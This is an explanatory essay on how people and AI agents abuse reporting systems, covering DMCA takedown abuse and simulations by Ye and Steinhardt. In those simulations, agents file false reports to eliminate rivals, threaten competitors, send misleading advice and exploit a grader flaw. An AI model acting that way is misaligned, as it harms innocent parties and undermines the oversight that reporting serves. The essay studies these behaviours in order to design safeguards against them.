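Traceable sources would have helped more with the smear and the list of bans. If every entry on the list had shown who added it, when, and on what evidence, the agent would have seen that whoever wrote it had no authority and no evidence. If Microsoft's forum had required accusers to link to the record of what they saw, the agent that alleged "probing" would have had nothing to link to. The platform should attach these links itself, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives to a claim,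 even when nothing confirms that the claim came from that source.

Once a verifier can trace reports to their sources, it can count the sources instead of the reports. The 299 comments on Microsoft's forum trace back to no observations, and five reports about the haulier's backup trace back to one log entry. This count can still be too high. Bara points out that sources that look separate may share a cause nobody recorded, and that agents have a reason to hide where they got a claim if independent reports carry more weight.

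An agent can also count too few independent reports. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost perfectly, but it made their estimates worse when several reports from one source had erred independently. The rule also made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse in that situation, but it improved them when the later reports added nothing new.

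The models in that study assume a known level of dependence between reports, but a safety desk usually won't know it. The desk is then safer counting each source once. This may undercount three real witnesses, but the desk can still open the log and find what they saw. If it instead counts three copies of one report as separate evidence, it may cut off the haulier's login before anyone has checked the log.

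## How people abuse reporting systems

Most of the agents described so far seem to have believed the accusations they passed on. But people also file reports they know to be false, and platforms have dealt with such reports for decades. People tend to use reports to harm others under four conditions: filing a report takes little effort, the platform sanctions the target before anyone checks the report, the target has to prove the report wrong, and false reporters go unpunished.

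A false report is worth filing, for someone who cares only about the payoff, if

p × G > c + q × F

Here p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction, G is the reporter's gain from the sanction, c is the cost of filing, q is the chance that someone punishes the reporter, and F is the penalty. Imposing sanctions without checking reports raises p. A target that struggles to prove its innocence stays under sanction for longer, which raises G. Suppose a false report against the haulier would win the importer $1,000 of loads. If filing costs ten cents and nobody punishes false reports, false reporting pays even if only one report in 5,000 succeeds.

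### How a copyright notice works

The best-documented example is the US system for copyright complaints, which Congress created in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A platform that follows the Act's procedure doesn't owe damages when its users infringe copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists the steps. A copyright owner sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the offending material. The platform promptly removes the material and tells whoever posted it. A user who thinks this was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court first.

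Nobody in this procedure has to check whether the notice is true. A platform that refuses a notice may be liable if the notice was right, so removing the material is usually safer.

The procedure also demands more of the accused user than of the accuser. The accuser must state a good-faith belief that the material infringes, but risks perjury only over the claim to act for the copyright owner. The user must declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, provide a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even if the accuser never answers, the material can stay offline for two working weeks.

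Karaganis and Urban (2015) write in *The Rise of Robo Notice* that one purpose of the copyright takedown system is to provide a cheap and fairly fast alternative to lawsuits. A musician who finds 500 pirated copies of a song needs that alternative, but someone who owns no copyright can fill in the same form just as cheaply.

### How many notices are false

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield reviewed a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's web search. All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material didn't match the work it supposedly copied, which suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set.

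Google paid for part of this research, but neither it nor the other funder had any say in the results. A critique on a University of Akron blog argues that the "questionable" notices are much less questionable than the study suggests. The critique has a point, because a notice that describes a work badly may still be about a real infringement. The mismatches are harder to defend, but they look more like software errors than malice. The study is therefore better evidence that nobody checked the notices than that people lied.

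In a second sample, about Google's image search, 70% of the requests raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests, all of them probably invalid, which means about 36% of everyone else's were questionable. When filing takes little effort, one determined sender can distort the figures for a whole system.

YouTube tries to separate abuse from error. Its reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests sent through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders contested about 267,000 of the removals requested through the form, or 9.9%, so there were about 2.7 million such removals. If YouTube accepted the same share of requests as in late 2023, it received roughly 190,000 abusive ones.

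YouTube also has tools that only some rightsholders can use. YouTube published these figures for the second half of 2023:

| Tool | Judged abusive | Otherwise invalid | Led to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool (limited access) | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise web form (limited access) | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

Abuse was far more common where anyone could file. Some of this difference is probably due to who the users are, since a film studio with a legal department would send fewer false notices whichever form it used. Limiting access is also risky, because a trusted accuser's mistakes affect more people. A news channel once gave YouTube's Content ID system public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's.

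The abuse figures count only the attempts that YouTube caught. A false notice that fooled its reviewers would appear in the table as a removal.

### A folk song and 117,000 web pages

The musician Samantha Shokin lost a recording with 125,000 views to a copyright notice. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reports that a company called Media Nov Records claimed her version of a Bulgarian folk song, although the song is in the public domain. The company advertises automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition".

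YouTube rejected both of Shokin's counter-notices. The second time, it wrote that it was unclear whether Shokin had "a valid reason" and advised Shokin to contact the copyright holder, which in practice meant Media Nov. In late 2023, YouTube rejected 76% of counter-notices because they were incomplete or didn't explain the uploader's rights, and forwarded only 21% to the accuser. Many of the rejected uploaders may have had no valid claim, but Shokin had the original recordings.

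Media Nov ignored Shokin's emails but withdrew the claim within minutes of hearing from a reporter, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov didn't explain which of its works had matched the recording. The claim may have been an honest mistake, which would have caused Shokin the same trouble as a deliberate false claim. A sample company had been selling Shokin's voice to music producers, so software could have found it in a client's track and mistaken the original for the copy.

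Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses two men in Vietnam of using at least 65 accounts to report more than 117,000 web pages. The men were apparently connected with websites that sell printed T-shirts, and many of the pages belonged to rival shops. They gave false names and claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and several sports teams. On some forms, they entered "TESTTT" as the company name. Google still removed a significant number of the pages from its search results, because a notice with all the required elements will probably lead to removal.

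All four conditions held. Opening an account was free, and Google acted before it knew whether the claims were true. The shops had to find out why they had lost customers and then ask Google to restore their pages. One retailer had more than 35,000 pages targeted between August and December 2022 and lost over $5 million in revenue. One of the men apparently had so little fear of punishment that he advertised the method in a YouTube video.

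The men never appeared in court, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), and nobody tested Google's figures. The court banned the men from sending more false notices or opening new Google accounts. Google asked for no money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*.

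### Why the law against false notices seldom works

Google relied partly on section 512(f) of the US Copyright Act, which makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright liable for the damages and legal fees of those harmed by the misrepresentation. Few targets of false notices win claims under this section. Default judgments are the main way to win, according to *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, which has covered these cases for years.

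The main obstacle is the word "knowingly". Courts generally ask whether the sender actually believed the notice, however unreasonable the belief. In a case from August 2026, a local news outlet in Waltham, Massachusetts, had posted clips of city meetings, and the organisation that filmed the meetings had YouTube remove 15 of the clips. The clips might have been fair use, which US law allows without permission. A staff member at the organisation had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video about it, and decided that the unedited clips didn't qualify. The court held that this was enough, according to *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* on Eric Goldman's blog. The court added that even a plan to censor the outlet would have made no difference.

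The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls this "an alarmingly low bar" in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* and plans to appeal. Under the rule, carelessness can also work as a defence for senders of automated notices, because a sender that never looks at the material doesn't know that its accusation is false. Some courts have begun to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the target still has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

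Suing is also rarely worth the money. The law firm Finnegan describes a case in which a blogger received $960 for lost work and time, while the lawyers' fees came to $22,264. Some awards are larger, such as $501,000 in March 2026 for the removal of a profitable island in the video game Fortnite, but that was another default judgment, and a defendant who ignores the court may never pay. Courts have also ruled that section 512(f) replaces some other claims a target could bring, and that it doesn't let judges order a sender to stop. Google could also sue the T-shirt sellers for breaking its terms of service, but a shop has no such contract with a stranger who reports it.

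Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copyright Office Says Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers* (2020) reports that the Copyright Office supported the strict standard in 2020. The Office argued that only actual knowledge should count, because a lower standard could end up "deterring legitimate takedown or put-back requests". Section 512(f) also covers put-back requests, or counter-notices, so a lower standard would make it riskier for people like Shokin to defend themselves.

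### Mass reporting

Copyright abuse usually needs only one convincing notice, but in mass reporting, many accounts complain about the same person to try to get that person suspended. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other government critics. Some members created fake accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the impostor.

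It is hard to know how typical these targets are. Platforms choose which campaigns to disclose, and they rarely tell suspended users who complained or whether the complaints caused the suspension. Carolina Are's *Flagging as a silencing tool* (2023) studied Instagram and TikTok users who blamed malicious reports for the loss of their accounts or posts, focusing on content about sex and nudity. People who post such content are plausible targets because their posts often come close to breaking the rules, so a reviewer can easily uphold a complaint. But most of the users in the study could only guess why they had lost their accounts.

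A platform that ignores the number of complaints and judges each one on its merits is still vulnerable if every complaint leads to a new review. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 2% of complaints against innocent accounts, and their errors are independent. After 50 complaints, the chance of at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The chance would be lower if the errors were correlated, but each new complaint would still give the attacker another try. Merging the complaints into one case, as with the 60 late confirmations, removes those extra tries.

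### Retaliation and rivalry in marketplaces

On eBay, buyers and sellers once rated each other, and some sellers used their ratings to punish complaints. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was negative, leave a negative one in return, even if the buyer had done nothing wrong. These ratings took little effort to leave, appeared on the buyer's profile unchecked, and were difficult to remove. The threat of retaliation alone was often enough to keep buyers quiet about a bad sale.

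In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative or neutral ratings. The economists Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl studied the effects in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016). Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate, which suggests that sellers who had been doing badly improved their service. But sellers could no longer warn each other about dishonest buyers, and a buyer could now threaten a seller with a bad rating without fearing one in return.

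False complaints can also shut down a seller's business during a busy season. A company that sold folding playpens, and allegedly got up to 98% of its revenue through Facebook and Instagram, received false copyright notices during the 2019 holiday season. A court put its lost profits at $317,000, according to *A 512(f) Case Leads to a Rare Damages Award* on Eric Goldman's blog. The attack on Google's retail customer also continued into the holidays. If a platform takes two weeks to restore a shop in December, the accuser may have succeeded in hurting the seller's business even if everyone later agrees that the complaint was false.

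### Suspending people who file false reports

The European Union tries to deal with repeat offenders without a lawsuit. Article 23 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. A notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see the problem without any real analysis. The platform has to consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the consequences were, and the person's intent, if it can be identified.

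This avoids the main weakness of section 512(f), because nobody has to prove what the reporter believed. But "manifestly" excludes most of the difficult cases. The importer's report about the nightly backup wouldn't qualify, since a reader needs the backup contract to see that the report is wrong. Its 60 reports about late confirmations wouldn't qualify either, because they were all accurate.

The Act requires platforms to publish how many people they suspend in this way, and Google does so in reports such as its *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). A low number could mean that few people abuse the system or that the platform seldom looks for them.

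YouTube's experience suggests that suspension has limited effect where accounts are free, since someone who has 65 accounts can lose one and carry on. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* puts the abuse rate on YouTube's public form at 8.6% in early 2021. The rate fell to 6.17% in late 2023 but was still above 6% in 2025. It might be much higher without the closures.

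### The case against making reports harder

Most reports are not malicious. Even on YouTube's public form, 86% of requests in late 2023 led to removal, and about half of the rejected ones were invalid rather than malicious, for example because the sender had confused copyright with trademark.

A platform's acceptance rate is a poor measure of how honest the people reporting to it are. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 255 million web addresses in copyright requests to its search engine, Bing, in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, Reddit removed only 55% of the items that rightsholders reported, according to Van der Sar in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. People who report to Reddit are unlikely to be that much less honest than people who report to Microsoft. The two companies receive different kinds of notices, and Microsoft's figure leaves out requests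 that failed a preliminary review. The companies may also differ in how closely they check the notices.

Barriers to reporting can deter honest reporters more than dishonest ones. In the inequality above, a fee raises c by the same amount for everybody. The importer would pay $20 for a chance at $1,000 of loads, but an agent that only saw something wrong gains nothing from reporting it, so its operator may not pay even $1. A fee could therefore reduce the number of reports and raise the share that are strategic. Requiring reporters to give their names has a similar problem, because it exposes honest reporters to the retaliation that kept eBay's buyers quiet.

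Checking reports before acting on them has no such effect on honest reporters, apart from the delay. It lowers p for false reports much more than for true ones. But checks take time and money, which is why Google and YouTube automate so much of the work. Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which automated notices push platforms to process them automatically, which rewards senders who automate.

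### What agents would change

Agents would strengthen the first condition, easy filing, more than any other. Copyright enforcement already shows how many reports people can send when filing is easy and fast. Google's search engine received requests to remove about 5 billion web addresses in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* (2025). Around 35% weren't in Google's index, in some cases because the senders' software had predicted the addresses of pirate pages before Google found them. Van der Sar reports another 3.4 billion between early May and early December 2026, or about 16 million a day, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*.

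Those programs mostly match titles and files. Until recently, a person had to read the evidence and write an account of it to complain about someone's conduct. An agent can do both in seconds, and its complaint will probably look more careful than one from a company called "TESTTT". If the importer's agent filed one report a minute, and each took two hours to investigate, one day's reports would take one investigator 72 forty-hour weeks.

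Because agents act quickly, platforms are also more tempted to impose sanctions before checking an accusation. An agent that really is stealing addresses could copy all of them while an investigator is still opening the log, so a platform has more reason to cut off an accused agent immediately than to remove a folk song immediately. The importer can exploit this by choosing accusations that sound urgent.

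Disproving false reports may or may not be easier when the accused is an AI agent rather than a person. The haulier's agent can answer 60 complaints without getting tired or frightened, and it has no home address to reveal. But a person at the haulier may still have to find the backup contract and decide whether to show it to a platform that competitors also use.

False reports would probably become harder to punish under a rule like section 512(f). The importer could truthfully say it never read its agent's reports and didn't know any were false. If it can also open new accounts for free, suspending the agent that filed the reports would barely affect the importer.

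## What AI agents do with the power to remove rivals

The men who reported rival T-shirt shops could win customers by filling in a free form, and the recipient often acted on it without checking. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave AI agents a similar opportunity. Their agents gave up nothing to file a report, every report removed its target, and nobody punished false reports. By the inequality for false reports, such an agent benefits from lying if it gains anything from the removal.

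### Three simulated settings

In the marketing contest, each agent advertised a product on social media. Every round it wrote a post, and each of 64 simulated users could vote for one favourite. An agent's reward was the number of votes it received, and it could see the most popular posts from the previous round.

In the chatbot contest, the simulation paired agents at random and gave both the same user request. Five simulated users voted on the answers, and the winner scored a point. Each agent saw its last opponent's answer and a leaderboard.

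In the fishery, agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish. Each could catch up to 100 per round, after which the remaining fish bred. Every agent saw what the others had caught. If the stock fell below 100, the fishery collapsed and nobody earned anything more.

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16, 32 or 64 agents in the two contests and 4 to 20 in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt gave the agents written rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. They also told the agents that reporting violations was every agent's responsibility and that a report might get its target banned. In fact, any report removed its target, and the removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

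Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad ones in two ways. In one, they trained a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, fishing or reports. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They trained the good agents in these runs the same way, but on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain a difference between the two groups.

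The other way was to give a model hostile instructions. The mildest version told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but didn't mention reports. A stronger one hinted that the enforcement system could remove competitors, and the most explicit told the agent to use reports to remove them. The good agents in these runs had friendly instructions.

### Who lost their place

In the marketing and chatbot contests, reports from agents with bad training were false much more often than reports from good agents, although nobody had told or trained the agents to lie. Innocent agents disappeared nearly as fast as guilty ones. In the fishery, agents with the same bad training reported mostly real violations, and guilty agents disappeared faster than innocent ones.

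In the two contests, agents told only to win at all costs filed somewhat more false reports than good agents, but they approached the level of the badly trained agents only when the instructions also hinted at abuse. In the fishery, even the mildest hostile instructions led to far more false reports than bad training did. The fishery collapsed within three rounds because the agents had reported each other until few were left, not because the fish ran out.

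Ye and Steinhardt also scored how well the reports separated guilty agents from innocent ones. A score of 1 means the reports did no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 roughly means that guilty agents were removed at twice the rate of innocent ones.

| Setting | Bad training | Told to win at all costs | Abuse hinted at | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
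| Chatbots | 1.10 | 2.18 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Fishery | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

In five of the 12 cases, removing agents at random would have worked better. The lowest scores may be slightly too low, because an agent counted as guilty if it broke a rule at any point in the run. An agent removed in round two had little time to break one, so early victims looked more innocent than they might have turned out to be.

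Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Like the first model, with bad training it filed more false reports than accurate ones in the two contests, and mostly accurate ones in the fishery. This seems to be the only replication so far.

A real platform would probably have far fewer bad agents than half. But if any report removes its target, even one bad agent among 64 could remove 15 others by filing one false report each round.

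### Reports that may have been true

Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if a model judge, GPT-5 mini, had not found a clear violation by the target. To check this judge, they had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, read the full transcripts of more than 2,000 agents. The next table compares the two models' findings.

| Setting | Agents the main judge found guilty | Agreement between the judges | Share of cleared agents that the stronger judge found guilty |
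|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 31% | 89% | 13% |
| Chatbots | 56% | 81% | 28% |
| Fishery | 55% | 82% | 37% |

In all three settings, the main judge missed violations more often than it found ones that hadn't occurred, so some reports counted as false were probably true. If the chatbots had reported agents at random from among those the main judge cleared, the stronger judge would have upheld 28% of the reports.

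This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between good and bad agents, because the same judge assessed the reports of both. The bad agents would have had to be unusually good at spotting violations that the judge missed.

The count can also understate false accusations. A report counted as accurate if its target had broken any rule, even if the reporter had accused it of something else. An agent that made up a fraud accusation against a rival could get credit for an accurate report because the rival had made a false claim about its own product.

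### What the agents wrote

The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted. GPT-5.4 searched 896 transcripts from the marketing contest for agents that linked reporting to beating a competitor. It found this far more often among the badly trained agents than among the good ones. One agent reported the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

In an example from Ye and Steinhardt, an agent reasons that a rival's post "might be taking away potential customers" and then reports the post as misleading. A platform or verifier that saw only the report would not learn the agent's motive.

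Some of the reports that GPT-5.4 labelled as abuse may have been true. It applied the label even if the agent cited a real violation, as long as the agent also mentioned that removing the target would help it compete. If the importer's agent reported a real theft by the haulier and noted that more loads would now be available, its report would get the same label as one about a made-up theft.

A few badly trained agents also used private messages against their rivals. In the marketing contest, some threatened competitors or asked other agents to report a third agent. In the fishery, some tried to influence a competitor by threatening to report it. This is a serious threat when any report leads to removal.

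In the chatbot contest, some agents sent opponents misleading advice to get them to give weak answers or break the rules. If an opponent had followed the advice, a report against it would have been accurate, and a verifier that read only the answer would have upheld it. Ye and Steinhardt found few of these messages and don't say how often they worked.

### Strategy or carelessness

Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the badly trained agents abused reports strategically. Their main evidence is the difference between the settings. They argue that in the two contests, an agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor broke a rule. In the fishery, an agent that takes too many fish harms everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report real offenders.

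The competing explanation is that bad advice and insecure code taught the agents to work carelessly, including when they report other agents. A careless agent would also make fewer mistakes in the fishery than in the marketing contest, because it can see every catch in the fishery. In the contest, it sees only the most popular posts and may not know whether their claims are true.

Guilty agents were also more common in the fishery than in the marketing contest, so random accusations would be right more often in the fishery. But the main judge found about the same share of guilty agents among the chatbots (56%) as in the fishery (55%), and the badly trained chatbots still filed mostly false reports. The share of guilty agents therefore can't explain the whole pattern, although each chatbot saw much less of its rivals' conduct than each fisher did.

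The incentives support the strategic explanation less well than Ye and Steinhardt suggest. In the marketing contest, removing any rival frees votes for the others. But in the chatbot contest, an agent's chance of scoring depends on its opponent in that round, so removing an average rival doesn't earn the agent extra points. The only benefit may be a higher place on the leaderboard.

In the fishery, a selfish agent gains from removing careful fishers too. The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full, by 225 fish per round (0.3 × 1,500 × 0.5). Two agents could catch the maximum of 100 each in every round without exhausting the lake, while 20 agents could catch only about 11 each. A selfish agent that understood this would have reported careful fishers as well as greedy ones. The badly trained agents mostly didn't, so either they hadn't worked this out or they weren't mainly pursuing their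 own advantage.

The agents with hostile instructions came closer to this ruthless strategy, but they took it so far that they ended the runs. Ye and Steinhardt see their reporting as indiscriminate obedience and contrast it with the more selective reporting of the badly trained agents. The two groups also ran on different versions of the same model, which may explain part of the difference.

The number of competitors did not clearly affect the rate of false reports. If all 64 users vote, removing one of 16 marketing agents frees about four votes for the other 15, while removing one of 64 frees about one vote for the other 63. The average gain to each remaining agent is about 17 times smaller in the larger group. A strategic agent might still file as many false reports, because filing them has no downside, but a careless agent that never considered the gain might do the same.

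In the marketing contest, bad agents filed more false reports after training on 20,000 bad examples than after training on 10,000. This doesn't settle the question either, since more training on sloppy work could make an agent sloppier as well as more ruthless.

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of strategy, because a careless agent has little reason to mention eliminating competitors. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, treats agents' explanations as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused their behaviour.

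The chatbots' instructions may also have encouraged them to connect reporting with winning. Early trials had produced few reports, so Ye and Steinhardt told every chatbot to consider both its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent deserved a report. The good chatbots received the same instruction and still filed few false reports, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

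Some of the false reports were probably strategic, since a few agents wrote that theirs were, but the experiment doesn't show how many. A better test would be to run the marketing contest again and tell the agents that votes for a removed agent's post will be discarded. If they filed just as many false reports, they probably weren't doing it to win votes.

### Ordinary models and other kinds of sanction

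Unlike Ye and Steinhardt, who made their bad agents on purpose, *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary models under pressure. Four leading models of the time debated a topic after being told that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In one version, the agents voted on whose proposal was worst, and the group eliminated an agent after each round.

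The votes mostly followed the quality of the proposals, but a model judge also found signs of scapegoating, or criticising an opponent to protect oneself. The average score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on one task, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on another. Some of this rise may be due to which models survived to the third round. In a version without voting, increasing the group from four agents to ten had little effect on how competitively they behaved, just as adding competitors had little effect on false reports.

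Agents can also misdirect sanctions when they have nothing to gain. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed tokens to a shared pot and could then pay to fine each other. The option to fine lowered the agents' contributions in the final round by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12 tokens in a comparable study. Agents that contributed more also tended to receive more fines, though this pattern was unstable. Fining a generous player costs money and discourages generosity, so this looks more like poor judgement than strategy. This result makes it more plausible that carelessness explains some of the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment.

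Agents that can write their own rules might not choose to punish each other. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents discuss rules in 30 runs across three settings. The agents never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another, and left penalties to an overseer or the system. One reason to avoid such a rule is that each agent would prefer someone else to pay for enforcement, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out about a similar game. Ye and Steinhardt avoid this problem by making reports free, but this makes false reports free too.

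A case at Google DeepMind shows that agents with something to gain can also make true accusations. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes how 100 agents competed to solve 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Nine agents exploited the flaw readily, five joined in after hesitating, and 24 refused and protested. Most of the others never noticed.

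The protesters filed complaints and posted public warnings, but nobody monitored the complaints channel, and the protesters had no power to remove a cheater or a false proof. They also stood to gain from their complaints, because a solved problem was no longer available to them. One demanded that the organisers take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. The accusation was still true, and the organisers could check it because the false proofs were in a shared library.

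### How much an interested report is worth

If the importer's agent would report the haulier whether or not the haulier had done anything wrong, its report, like a copied one, is evidence of neither guilt nor innocence.

A platform usually can't tell which reporters would accuse a rival regardless of the facts. Suppose 1% of agents are guilty. Suppose also that an honest rival reports half of the guilty agents it examines and 1% of the innocent ones, while a strategic rival reports every agent it examines. The next table shows how likely a reported agent is to be guilty, depending on how many rivals are strategic.

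| Share of rivals that are strategic | Factor by which a report multiplies the odds | Probability that the target is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 25 | 20% |
| 10% | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% |

A report loses most of its value even if only one rival in ten is strategic. Honest rivals accuse so few innocent agents that the strategic ones file more than 90% of the false reports.

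A report deserves less weight if the reporter would gain as much from removing an innocent target as a guilty one. The importer would get the haulier's loads whether or not the haulier had stolen anything, so its accusation should count for little. A customer whose parcels keep disappearing also has an interest in the case, but removing an innocent carrier wouldn't stop the thefts, so the customer has a reason to accuse the right agent. Similarly, the fishers had a stronger reason to report the greediest among them. A report against the reporter's own interest deserves even more weight, for example if the importer accuses the only carrier that serves its warehouse.

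Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms could take such rivalries into account when they assess a report. But a platform should discount only the reporter's word, not the records the reporter cites. A log entry that shows unauthorised copying is equally good evidence whoever reports it, provided that the reporter didn't forge the entry or trick the haulier's agent into copying the data.

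## How to penalise false reports without silencing honest ones

If a platform gives little weight to reports from rivals, fewer false reports succeed, but a rival that loses nothing when a false report fails can keep filing more. The platform can penalise false reports to stop this. However, people and agents who report honestly are sometimes wrong, and a penalty large enough to deter a rival may also deter honest reporters.

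### How sure an honest reporter has to be

Suppose the haulier's removal is worth 10 to the importer, in whatever unit the platform uses for penalties. A false report fools the verifier 20% of the time, and the rest of the time the importer pays a penalty F. Filing a false report isn't worthwhile if

0.2 × 10 < 0.8 × F

so F has to be more than 2.5.

Now suppose an honest agent sees something suspicious. It has no stake in the case and values a valid report at 1. Let q be the probability that its suspicion is correct, and assume for now that the verifier judges its report correctly. With a penalty of 2.5, it gains from reporting only if

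q × 1 > (1 − q) × 2.5

which means 3.5q > 2.5, or q > 0.714. The honest agent therefore stays silent unless it is more than 71% sure. A flag from the monitor in the earlier example meant only a 16% chance of guilt, so an agent with equally good evidence would keep it to itself, even if a verifier could settle the matter in minutes.

More generally, let p be the chance that a false report fools the verifier, G the rival's gain from a removal, and V the value of a valid report to an honest agent. The smallest penalty that deters the rival is pG / (1 − p), and under that penalty the honest agent reports only if

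q > pG / (pG + (1 − p)V)

The next table keeps G at 10 and V at 1.

| False reports that fool the verifier | Penalty needed to deter the rival | Confidence an honest reporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 34% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 50% | 10 | 91% |
| 80% | 40 | 98% |

A better verifier lets the platform use a smaller penalty, which makes honest agents more willing to report. The verifier also has to recognise true reports, because if it wrongly rejects more than 29% of them (1 / 3.5), a penalty of 2.5 will deter even an agent that is certain of what it saw from reporting.

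A reward for valid reports would also help. With a reward of 5, a successful false report is worth 15 to the rival, so the penalty has to rise to 3.75. But a valid report is worth 6 to the honest agent, which needs to be only 38% sure to report. Ye and Steinhardt suggest small bonuses for verified reports but warn that each such addition creates new ways to attack the system. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each violation it reports has a reason to provoke violations.

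The platform can also penalise only the reports that the verifier disproves, and not those it merely can't confirm. Honest mistakes often contain some truth, as the report about the nightly backup did, so a verifier may be unable to disprove them. If it disproves only half of honest mistakes, the expected penalty for one falls to 1.25, and the honest agent needs to be 56% sure to report. This works only if made-up reports are easier to disprove than honest mistakes, and a clever rival would choose accusations that are hard to disprove.

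### Five rules for handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt found that agents abused a rule under which any report removed its target. They then tried four stricter rules in the same three simulated settings.

Under the simplest of these, called Checked, a verifier examines each report before the platform acts. The verifier is a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a large one would cost too much to run on every report. It reads the rules, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, but not the target's private reasoning. It gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform removes the target only if the score is 1. A reporter whose report fails can try again in the next round without penalty.

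Backfire penalises a reporter by removing it if the verifier rejects its report. An honest agent that makes one mistake is therefore removed, just as a persistent liar is.

RepVote instead gives each reporter a reputation score:

reputation = (2 + v) / (2 + 1 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the reporter's reports that the verifier upheld, and f is the number it rejected. The 2 and the 1 are the prior, which treats a new reporter as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so its reputation starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the verifier examines the target once that score reaches 2/3. A new reporter can therefore trigger a check alone, but a reporter with a lower reputation needs support from others. The verifier's decision then raises or lowers the reputation of every reporter who contributed to the score.

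EscRepVote increases the penalty for false reports in two steps. Ye and Steinhardt first multiply f by a penalty factor of 3, so that each false report counts three times as much as before. They then make the penalty grow with each false report from the same reporter, so that the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

The difference is clearest for a reporter with four valid reports and two false ones:

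- Equal weights: (2 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 2) = 6/9 = 0.67
- Asymmetric weights: (2 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 3 × 2) = 6/13 = 0.46
- Escalating penalties: (2 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 3 + 6) = 6/16 = 0.375

Equal weights give this reporter the same reputation as a newcomer, although a third of its reports were false. It can no longer trigger a check alone under either of the other weightings.

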